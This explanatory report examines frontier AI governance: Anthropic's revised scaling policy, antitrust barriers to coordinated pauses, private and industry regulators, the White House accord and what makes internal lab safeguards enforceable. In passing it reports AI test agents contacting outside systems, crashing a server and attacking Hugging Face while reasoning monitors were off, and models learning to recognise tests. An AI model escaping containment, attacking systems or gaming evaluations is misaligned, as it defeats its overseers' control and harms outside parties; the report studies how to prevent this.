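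Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise. It separates the safeguards the company plans to achieve whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the second group, "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally." That group includes security good enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, and a strong argument, at each danger threshold, that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely.

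Anthropic's own plans are more modest. It commits to maintaining or improving its protections against chemical and biological weapons. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report, which covers internal models if they pose significant extra risk. It must also publish a list of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

An appendix keeps a version of the pause, but makes it depend on competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

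| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
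| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These promises resemble the strategy of a player in an assurance game, who keeps the safeguard if confident that the others will. They do not cover the situation Anthropic is most likely to face, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or secretive. Anthropic would then have no clear lead and would not have strong evidence about every rival, and the appendix would not require it to delay anything.

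### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic's main argument, which concerns collective action, is that if one developer stopped while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledges that this situation had not arisen as of February.

In its announcement, Anthropic gave three further reasons. First, the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the company said that politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the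 safeguards it might need for more capable models were beyond any single company. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which had judged that its highest security level was "currently not possible".

Anthropic's spokespeople emphasized competitors more. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

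According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. Mowshowitz asks why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic could not. In GovAI's analysis, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund also worry that other companies will use the policy change as an excuse. They add that Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on anyone else, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or a board vote before deploying models above a certain capability.

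Even so, Williams and Freund came to accept the new policy after a negative first reaction. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the footnote had always made the promise conditional. If the company had kept the old text and then used the footnote, it would have had a reason to play down the added risk. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so might trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund prefer a company that is open about its constraints to one with a promise it will not keep.

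That is a fair defence of the company's honesty in February 2026, but a weaker one for the earlier versions. Williams and Freund note that many people understood the pause as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. The company benefited from their trust for more than two years.

### The threshold in November

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share-offering documents that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes this threshold as the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of improvement in AI. The company explained that it was judging by its "overall rate of progress" and the models it expected to build, not by what its current models had done. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold,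 "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the amendment is about where the company expects its research to go.

Under the old policy, if a model reached this threshold, Anthropic would have had to have the required safeguards in place, pause, or invoke the footnote. The old rules applied to particular models, so a forecast might not have triggered them. The February text commits the company to ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and outside review of Risk Reports, but it does not require a general pause at the threshold.

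If the appendix was the same in November as in February, the announcement also brought the appendix's first two promises closer to applying, because they use the same definition of a highly capable model. Whether Anthropic then had to delay anything would depend on its evidence about its rivals, which Anthropic itself judges. The company dropped its pause commitment, including the footnote, less than nine months before announcing that it had reached the kind of threshold the commitment was meant for.

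### Competition, evidence or measurement

The timing of the change and Anthropic's own statements suggest commercial pressure. The strongest sign is that Anthropic made its expensive requirements depend on what competitors do, instead of simply lowering them. The theory predicts this for a lab that fears being the only one keeping its commitments. Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already introduced at what it called a reasonable cost.

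New evidence explains the weakening of Anthropic's commitment less well than competition does, because RAND had already published its judgement about the highest security level when Anthropic renewed the commitment in October 2024. The change by 2026 was in the prospect of help from the government, which matters mostly because a government could have imposed the same burden on rivals.

Difficulty in measuring whether a model has crossed a threshold does not by itself explain why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. When Anthropic could not tell, it introduced the safeguards anyway, and it could have kept doing so. The new policy also relies on a threshold that is hard to measure, as the two November documents show. Ambiguity probably mattered in combination with competition, because a company under pressure can settle a doubtful case in its own favour and would find it hard to justify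 a pause to investors on evidence it calls inconclusive.

Competition is therefore the best explanation of the three, though one company's decision cannot prove it. One test is whether Anthropic strengthens its safeguards, as it promises in its appendix, if rivals adopt stronger ones that others can verify. If it does not, a lack of assurance about rivals was not the only thing holding it back.

### Promises that spread and become law

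Anthropic defends voluntary policies by saying that they were never meant to work alone. The company hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones. California, New York and the EU later required developers to write such frameworks. Regulators now expect a large part of what labs once volunteered. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a lab's policy, illustrates this by marking which passages come from the EU Code of Practice or the AI Act, which from SB 53 and which from neither.

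A good argument for making voluntary commitments, even if some later fail, is that they make regulation easier to pass. A lab that tries out a safeguard first shows that it is feasible, and a legislature is more willing to require something that companies already do. Once a rule applies to every lab, competitors have to keep the safeguard too.

The laws do not include everything companies promised. California and New York require companies to publish a framework and follow it, but not to pause. The EU Code goes further by requiring a company to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable before proceeding, although the company makes the first judgement itself. Anthropic also keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the Frontier Compliance Framework it uses to comply with SB 53, so its most ambitious promises may lie outside the text that California can most easily enforce. An unenforceable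 promise can still help to produce a law, but until it does, competitors can gain an advantage by doing less.

### Antitrust law and a joint slowdown

If no lab can slow down alone, labs could agree to slow down together, but American antitrust law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, without considering the reasons for them. A joint pause is, on its face, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

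Felstead uses a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the legal risk varies with the design. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract to pause carries the most risk. In a middle version, each lab signs separately with a shared auditor that runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a formal contract, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another's products.

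The features that would make a pause work, such as firm obligations, verification and consequences for defectors, would also prove that an agreement exists. A penalty clause between labs looks like a cartel's enforcement mechanism. Labs that want to check on one another may also have to share commercially sensitive information, which Felstead (2025) treats as a separate antitrust concern in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

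Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But with years of litigation and triple damages in prospect, a company's lawyers might well advise against a pause that a court would eventually have allowed.

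On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of their subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The complaint relies mainly on the essay and the other leaders' public replies. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites the July petition as a sign that the coordination began earlier.

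The claim looks difficult to prove on the public facts. The plaintiffs have to show an agreement, and endorsing an idea on social media is not clearly the same as agreeing to act on it. Hassabis, for example, said that the details still needed working out. But the suit could discourage further conversations between labs even if it fails. Amodei had foreseen this problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting.

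The plaintiffs do not object to a lab that slows down on its own, or to companies that ask the government for rules. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution because a lab that stops at a statutory threshold is obeying the law, not conspiring with its competitors. Such a statute could also supply the penalty that labs cannot safely impose on one another. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), these include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. President Trump had already rejected the September calls for regulation and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy".

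## Private regulators and industry bodies supervised by government

Labs cannot safely punish one another for dropping a safeguard, but an outside body could if a legislature gave it the power. Under several proposals, a private organisation licensed or supervised by a government agency would set technical standards and check whether labs meet them. The main attraction is expertise, because a private body can pay market salaries. It can also change a test faster than a legislature can change a law.

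### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which a legislature creates a commission to license private bodies that have technical credibility and are independent of the industry. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards. To be certified, a lab chooses a body, shows that it meets that body's standards and accepts an annual audit.

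In return, the lab gets a safe harbour from tort claims (lawsuits over wrongful injury or damage) when someone else misuses its model. If a criminal used a certified lab's model to defraud a pensioner, the pensioner could sue the criminal but not the lab. The protection does not apply if the lab was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private body can withdraw it if the lab breaks the standards. Ball sets no rule on funding but expects the bodies to compete on cost, so the labs would presumably pay them.

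The commission can also revoke a private body's licence, for example if the body ignored violations. Every lab the body had certified would then lose its protection, including labs that had done nothing wrong. Ball intends this threat to keep labs away from a body known to be lenient.

A similar Californian bill, SB 813, was pending in April 2026, according to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). The bill would create a commission to license "independent verification organizations", whose approval would give a lab some protection from liability.

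### Regulators that compete for clients

In *Regulatory Markets*, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that government require every company in a sector to buy the services of a licensed private regulator. The government decides what result it wants, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve that result, and it audits them afterwards. Companies can choose among the licensed regulators and switch later.

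The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, monitors its clients and penalises violations. A bank regulator, for instance, might build software that continually samples a bank's transactions and tests its AI systems. Hadfield and Clark doubt that the public sector would build such tools itself, and they expect competition to reward whoever finds the cheapest way to achieve the result the government sets.

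They first circulated the idea in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-2. It is still a proposal, but it has been influential. Ball names it as one of the main inspirations for the certification scheme, and in 2024 the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt argued for a market in AI testing companies.

### The model of the securities brokers

A self-regulatory organisation is an industry body that makes and enforces binding rules for its members under government supervision. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Every US brokerage firm must belong to it to trade securities, and members' fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. FINRA writes rules on matters such as fraud, record-keeping and how firms supervise their staff. It inspects members, fines them and can permanently bar them from the business.

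The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and requires a majority of its directors to come from outside the industry. A major rule change needs the SEC's approval after public comment, which often takes a few months. A minor one takes effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

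Thomas would copy most of this for AI. Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every lab above certain thresholds to join the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group. Each lab would have a seat on the Forum's board alongside independent directors. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run further tests before release. The Forum could fine a developer that skipped these tests and suspend its model, and the agency could go to court if the Forum did nothing. The agency would also have the final say on rules and penalties, because the US Constitution limits how much government power Congress can hand to a private body.

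Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposes a looser version. A company would become a member of a new organisation once it had developed a frontier model. Professional auditors would check each year whether the company had followed its own safety framework. Audits against common standards would begin once the organisation had adopted some. Walker (2026), Google's head of global affairs, called the audits "voluntary" when announcing the plan, so it is unclear whether a lab could refuse one.

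In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind head Hassabis suggested starting with voluntary reviews up to 30 days before a release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough.

| | Ball's certification | Regulatory markets | Thomas's organisation | Google's and Hassabis's versions |
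|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | Licensed private bodies | Government sets outcomes; private regulators write the detail | The industry body, with agency approval | The new body, under federal oversight |
| Who pays? | Presumably the labs | The regulated companies | The labs, through fees | Mostly the industry |
| Who can punish a lab? | The private body, by withdrawing legal protection | The private regulator | The industry body and the agency | The body; under Hassabis's plan, a failed model would eventually stay off the US market |
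| Must a lab join? | No | Yes, but it chooses its regulator | Yes | Google: on developing a frontier model; Hassabis: not at first |

### The federal plan stalls

Hassabis published his essay on 14 July and hoped to have the body working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that within a week the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with help from the industry.

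The federal plan then stalled because a draft executive order failed to gain enough support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it, according to a Chinese account of reporting by The Information (李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

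By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to set up a standards body without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that they hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The companies had not settled the terms of membership or said what the body could do to a member that broke its rules, and they did not expect the first assessments to cover Meta.

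Meta signed the White House accord of 29 September, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. In it, the companies promise independent audits and "robust internal controls", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 4 December the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported a White House statement that the companies would set minimum oversight standards by 31 January 2027 and hire an external auditor (*US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027*, 2026).

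The labs' planned authority is structured like FINRA but lacks the two features that give FINRA its power, which are a law that requires firms to join and an agency that can overrule FINRA's decisions. Without them, the authority is still a form of private ordering, and it also lacks the protection from antitrust claims that a statute could provide.

### Brokers, reactors and chemical plants

FINRA's record is mixed. In 1994 researchers noticed that Nasdaq dealers, whom FINRA's predecessor was supposed to police, almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. The SEC responded by requiring a broader range of people on the predecessor's governing board, including members of the public. FINRA also failed to catch Bernie Madoff's fraud, and set up a whistleblower office afterwards. Thomas reports that the SEC has compared this model with the alternatives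 and consistently judged that its expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh its weaknesses.

Steele (2026) argues more cautiously in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* that such bodies can do a narrow job but cannot replace state oversight. The two views are compatible, since the SEC has always overseen FINRA.

Expelling a member would be much harder for an AI body than for FINRA, which has more than 3,000 member firms and can bar one with little effect on the financial system. An AI body might have a dozen members, some with hundreds of millions of users and contracts with the government that supervises the body. A threat to close one of those labs would not be very credible, so the body would need smaller penalties that it could realistically impose, such as suspending a single model.

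The nuclear industry is the most encouraging case. American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the Institute's teams inspect each plant, grade it and share the results with the chief executives of the other companies. Poor grades can also raise a plant's insurance costs. No agency supervises the Institute, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates the same plants and can shut them down.

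The Institute needed that backing. For years it criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania with little effect. In 1987 the Commission ordered the plant to close after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The Institute then pressured the owner's directors, and the company's leaders left.

Two features of the nuclear industry helped the Institute, and both are weaker in AI. Power companies mostly served separate regions, so they lost little by sharing their mistakes with one another, whereas AI labs compete for the same customers. Power companies also believed that another serious accident could close every reactor in the country, while an AI lab might expect to gain customers from a rival's accident.

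The chemical industry shows what can happen when an industry regulates itself with no government regulator in the background and no real penalty. Its American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to accept codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety, but in the early years no outsider checked whether they complied.

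*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using a federal inventory in which factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by toxicity and adjusted for the size and type of each factory. They found that members improved more slowly than non-members. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later compared similar plants up to 2001 and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

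Companies that join such a programme may differ from those that stay out, so King and Lenox's comparison alone cannot prove that joining made any company perform worse. But it is strong evidence against the idea that a shared code and peer pressure are enough. The labs' planned authority, with no supervisor and no announced penalties, currently looks more like Responsible Care than like FINRA. King and Lenox could measure the failure only because a federal law made every large factory report its emissions, whether or not it belonged to the programme. No law makes AI labs publish anything comparable about their internal work.

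### Leniency and capture

A private regulator that depends on its clients' fees has a reason to go easy on them, since an unhappy client can move to a competitor. Ball's answer is that all of a body's clients lose their protection if the body loses its licence. This works best when a body has several large clients that watch one another. Thomas points out that a specialised body with few members would create little such pressure. If one body certified all the leading labs, however, the commission might hesitate to strip protection from the whole industry over one member's misconduct.

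In a regulatory market, the government is supposed to catch lenient regulators by checking results. That works for common harms such as payment fraud, which produce plenty of data, but it works badly for catastrophes, which are rare. Suppose the clients of a strict regulator have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the clients of a lenient one have a 1% chance. The chance of going five years without a catastrophe is 99.5% under the strict regulator and still 95% under the lenient one. Their records would almost certainly look identical, although the lenient regulator's clients are ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe in a given year. The government would have to examine the regulators' methods instead, and Thomas argues that it would end up repeating much of their testing.

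A single compulsory body prevents companies from choosing among regulators, but its members may try to control it. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy examine Hassabis's plan and argue that relying on industry money creates a conflict of interest. They want to separate writing standards from testing models against them. A badly designed body could become the industry's own certification department, according to Huxiu's *美国拟建新AI监管机构，五大难题待解，对中国有何启示？* (2026).

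Thomas replies that technology companies already shape AI policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process with public comment would at least give outsiders a say. A small membership would also make each member easier to watch. Ball suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies and keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the boards. These measures would help, but Thomas's version also depends on a supervising agency that is willing to intervene. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, a likely source of expertise for any supervisor, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An agency in that position might be tough or lenient for political reasons.

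### Public values and legal shields

Critics object to letting companies or their hired regulators decide how much risk of disaster a society should accept in return for faster medical research, because this is not a technical question. Gondwe (2026) makes a criticism of this kind in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*.

Hadfield and Clark agree that such choices belong to accountable governments, so in their model the state defines the outcomes. But this leaves the choices with government only if the state defines the outcomes precisely. If a law required a "reasonably low" risk of catastrophe, whoever interpreted the phrase would make the real choice. In Thomas's design, the industry drafts the rules, but the agency can reject or change any of them, so elected officials have final authority.

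The objection to Ball's legal shield is that it weakens a lab's incentive to take precautions. Suppose a lab knows that another month of work would make its model much harder to use for building a weapon. Under ordinary negligence law, a lab that skipped that work might have to compensate the victims of a weapon built with its model. A certified lab would not have to, unless its conduct was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

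Ball replies that the lab must first meet a higher standard of care than it otherwise would, so it does more to prevent the harm. Legislators could also limit the shield, for example to incidents that cause less than $500 million in damage. Thomas adds that lawsuits do little to deter the worst disasters, because a lab could not pay the full cost of one and so has little reason to plan for it. That is a good argument for having safety rules as well as liability, but a poor one for removing liability for medium-sized harms that a lab could afford to pay for. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on whether the private standards are stricter than a jury's, which nobody can know before the bodies have written them.

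Ball would keep labs fully liable for harm from their own use of their models, including when a model escapes from a test and attacks someone. As a result, victims of an incident like the one at Hugging Face could still sue, but the certificate would offer labs no legal benefit for their internal conduct.

### What the body would need inside the lab

An outside body can act on an upstream decision only if it learns of the decision in time, but most of these designs rely on documents and yearly visits. Under Google's plan, auditors would work from predefined sets of documents, such as the reports that labs publish about their models. The audited lab could respond to the findings before the auditors finished their report and sent it to the organisation in confidence. A lab would also have to declare that it had followed its framework, but only before releasing a substantially new model.

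OpenAI's trouble with its test agents lasted from May to July. Auditors who visit on one randomly chosen day a year have about a one-in-five chance of arriving during a fault that lasts ten weeks. They would then have to recognise it from records that OpenAI's engineers had failed to understand. A later audit could still find the fault and help prevent a repeat, but it would probably come too late to stop an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which was over in less than three days.

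To do better, the body would need to know when a lab starts a major training run or gives its staff a new model. The lab would have to keep complete logs that neither its managers nor its models could alter, and report warning signs within hours. FINRA's rules similarly require its members to keep records and supervise their own employees. Auditors with more access than Google proposes could check that the logs were genuine.

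The body's power to stop a lab's work also depends on people inside the lab. Suspending a public model is fairly simple, because customers would notice if it stayed online. If the body ordered a lab to stop an internal experiment, someone there would need the authority and technical means to shut it down, and protection from being fired for doing so. Employees would also need a safe way to tell the body if the experiment continued in secret. The coordinated slowdown Hassabis envisions would depend on the same arrangements at every lab.

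## What makes a safeguard inside a company enforceable

An outside body that orders a lab to stop an experiment needs someone inside to carry out the order, and a safety officer whose managers ignore a stop order needs help from outside. The failures in the earlier cases suggest six conditions that a safeguard must meet to survive such a disagreement.

### Six conditions

The "holder" below is the person or body inside the lab that applies the safeguard.

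1. The duty is specific. OpenAI and the Midas Project read the same sentence about GPT-5.3-Codex differently, and nobody outside the company has settled who was right.
2. The holder has the information to apply it. OpenAI's engineers noticed strange traffic in May and did not understand it until July.
3. The holder has stop authority. After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of state attorneys general could demand that OpenAI stop its tests but could not order it to.
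4. The holder is independent of the people it checks in appointment, pay and removal. A private regulator that lives on its clients' fees is not.
5. An outside party can detect a breach and compel a remedy. For many of the promises that labs made to the White House in 2023, researchers could not tell whether the companies had kept them.
6. The rule is entrenched. Anthropic wrote its pause commitment and later removed it.

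Only the fifth condition is part of the meaning of "enforceable". The others determine whether a safeguard is worth enforcing, since a court could enforce a duty to hold monthly safety meetings even if the people attending had no authority to make decisions.

Labs sometimes behave well without meeting these conditions. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview although its written policy did not require it to. The conditions matter when the people in charge don't want to act safely. Some of the conditions may also be stricter than necessary. A holder with doubtful independence might be good enough if an outsider quickly learned of every decision it made. Entrenchment is harder to replace, because a company that is free to delete a rule can also remove any protections attached to it.

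### A duty that a lab can clearly breach

A usable duty names an event, an action, a deadline and the person who must act. OpenAI's Charter, an early statement of principles, promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a responsible rival and start helping it if that rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The action is drastic, but the promise fails this test because the Charter leaves much room to argue about when a rival is close and whether it is responsible.

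The events before the Hugging Face attack show what a better duty would have to cover. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, compiled a timeline from the company's disclosures. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to one evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed the cyber evaluations three days later. The monitors OpenAI uses to read its models' reasoning were not running on those evaluations.

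Suppose OpenAI had been bound by a rule that if an agent in a closed test contacts anything outside an approved list, whoever runs the test must suspend it within an hour, and only a safety committee may restart it. If the agents had made such contact, the advice of 27 June would have been a clear breach, and nobody would have needed to decide how dangerous the model was. Such rules also stay usable longer than rules about capabilities, because a lab can follow them whatever its next model can do.

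Under precise rules, a lab that runs thousands of tests would suspend many of them over harmless glitches, and staff would soon want a narrower definition of "contact". Precise rules also miss whatever their drafters did not imagine. A general duty of reasonable care can cover those gaps, but a court may need years to say what it requires, so combining the duty with precise rules works better than using either alone.

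Labs have a reason to put few commitments in enforceable documents. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, while keeping its older Preparedness Framework as a separate policy. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found that only the older one commits OpenAI to stop further development of a model that reaches a critical level of capability. The older document also covers internal use, while the newer one mostly concerns models that OpenAI deploys externally. The older document has outsiders test the safeguards, but the newer one provides only that the company "may" seek their input.

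The group is critical of OpenAI, and a company may have innocent reasons to keep a legal filing short. Even so, this is better evidence than the Codex dispute that legal liability leads labs to promise less, because the weaker wording appears in the document a state can enforce. The first condition will tend to fail if the lab alone decides what goes into the binding text, so someone else has to set a minimum for what it must include.

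### An outsider who can find out and go to court

To detect violations, an enforcer needs information that the lab does not select. An enforcer who relies on the company's announcements will learn about containment failures late, if at all. The useful sources are compulsory incident notices, logs that managers cannot edit, employees, and resident examiners.

The enforcer also needs standing, the legal right to bring a case, and a suitable remedy. Damages are rarely suitable, because nobody can put a price on a catastrophe that might have happened. An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, is more useful. If a lab dismissed its safety officer the day after she halted a training run, a judge could order the lab to reinstate her and keep the run suspended until a hearing. Managers who disobeyed would be in contempt of court, which judges can punish with daily fines and even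 jail.

An American court can issue an emergency order within days, and occasionally within hours, but the attack on Hugging Face was over too quickly for a court to have stopped it. A court can, however, protect a person inside the lab who is able to act in minutes, by imposing consequences on managers who overrule or punish that person.

Attorneys general who have the right to sue may choose not to, because they have other cases and elections to think about or do not want to upset a large local employer. US environmental law addresses this problem by letting private citizens sue when the government does not. Under the Clean Water Act, a citizen must give 60 days' notice before suing a polluter, and cannot sue if the government is already pursuing the case diligently. A similar rule for frontier labs would let others sue if an official failed to act. It would also produce some bad lawsuits,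 so a legislature might limit the right to a few named organisations.

### Who may change the rule

Safeguards vary in how entrenched they are, meaning how hard they are for the lab to change. At the weakest level, the lab can change a rule and then publish the new version, as SB 53 allows. Requiring advance notice is stronger because it gives outsiders time to object, and requiring consent is stronger still. The lab cannot change a statutory rule itself, although its lobbyists may persuade the legislature to change it.

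If a safeguard is too hard to change, a lab could be legally bound to run a test that its models had learned to recognise, or that no longer measured anything. One answer is to entrench the holder's powers and the procedure, but leave the technical tests easier to change. Another is to let a lab tighten a rule at once but require an outsider's approval to loosen it. Under that arrangement, Anthropic would have needed outside approval in 2024 to extend its testing interval after it missed a deadline.

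A company can also undermine a rule without changing it. It might cut the safety committee's staff, move risky work to a subsidiary the rule does not mention, or merge with a company that never agreed to it. A well-drafted safeguard therefore covers budgets, affiliates and successors.

### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", sets out four layers of control. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the main terms. Each company must "implement robust internal controls" to monitor its models, and must ensure that they do not hack into other systems. It must "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". An "independent committee of the board of directors" is to receive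 reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

This framework is better in scope than most product rules because its controls apply during training as well as deployment, and its wording about hacking covers the kind of incident that happened to Hugging Face. Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the framework a positive step in many ways but notes that it leaves questions about frontier AI governance unanswered (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

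The September text had no dates, but in early December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

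Nothing happens to a company that misses a date under the accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball found that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026).

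Consumer-protection law could still give the accord a little unintended legal force. If a lab falsely announced that its auditor had started work, consumer-protection officials could sue over the statement, much as California has sued over OpenAI's assurances about its testing. But if the lab admitted it had missed the deadline, there would be no false statement to sue over.

### The attorneys general's conditions on OpenAI

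The attorneys general of California and Delaware could bargain with OpenAI in October 2025 because it wanted them not to oppose its restructuring. California put its terms into a signed memorandum of understanding (California Department of Justice, 2025). The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar terms and explains that Delaware had a say because its attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

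The terms focus on the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit Foundation, not to the company the Foundation controls. The company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. The committee can demand precautions "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but may attend all of its board meetings.

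California's attorney general can also enforce the state's memorandum with OpenAI. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement "can only be terminated upon written consent of both Parties". The memorandum specifies no penalty, so the state would have to ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. Only the attorney general and OpenAI are parties, and the memorandum gives nobody else a right to enforce it.

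The committee has used its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. Kolter said the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain welcomes this but points out that the public does not know which models were involved or why.

| Condition | White House accord | Attorneys general's conditions |
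|---|---|---|
| Specific duty | Partly. It names four layers, and now dates, but sets no standard for a good control | Partly. The committee's powers are clear, but the public has no definition of "safety and security" |
| Informed holder | Partly. The board committee receives reports | Partly. The chair sees what the company's directors see, but the committee has no known staff |
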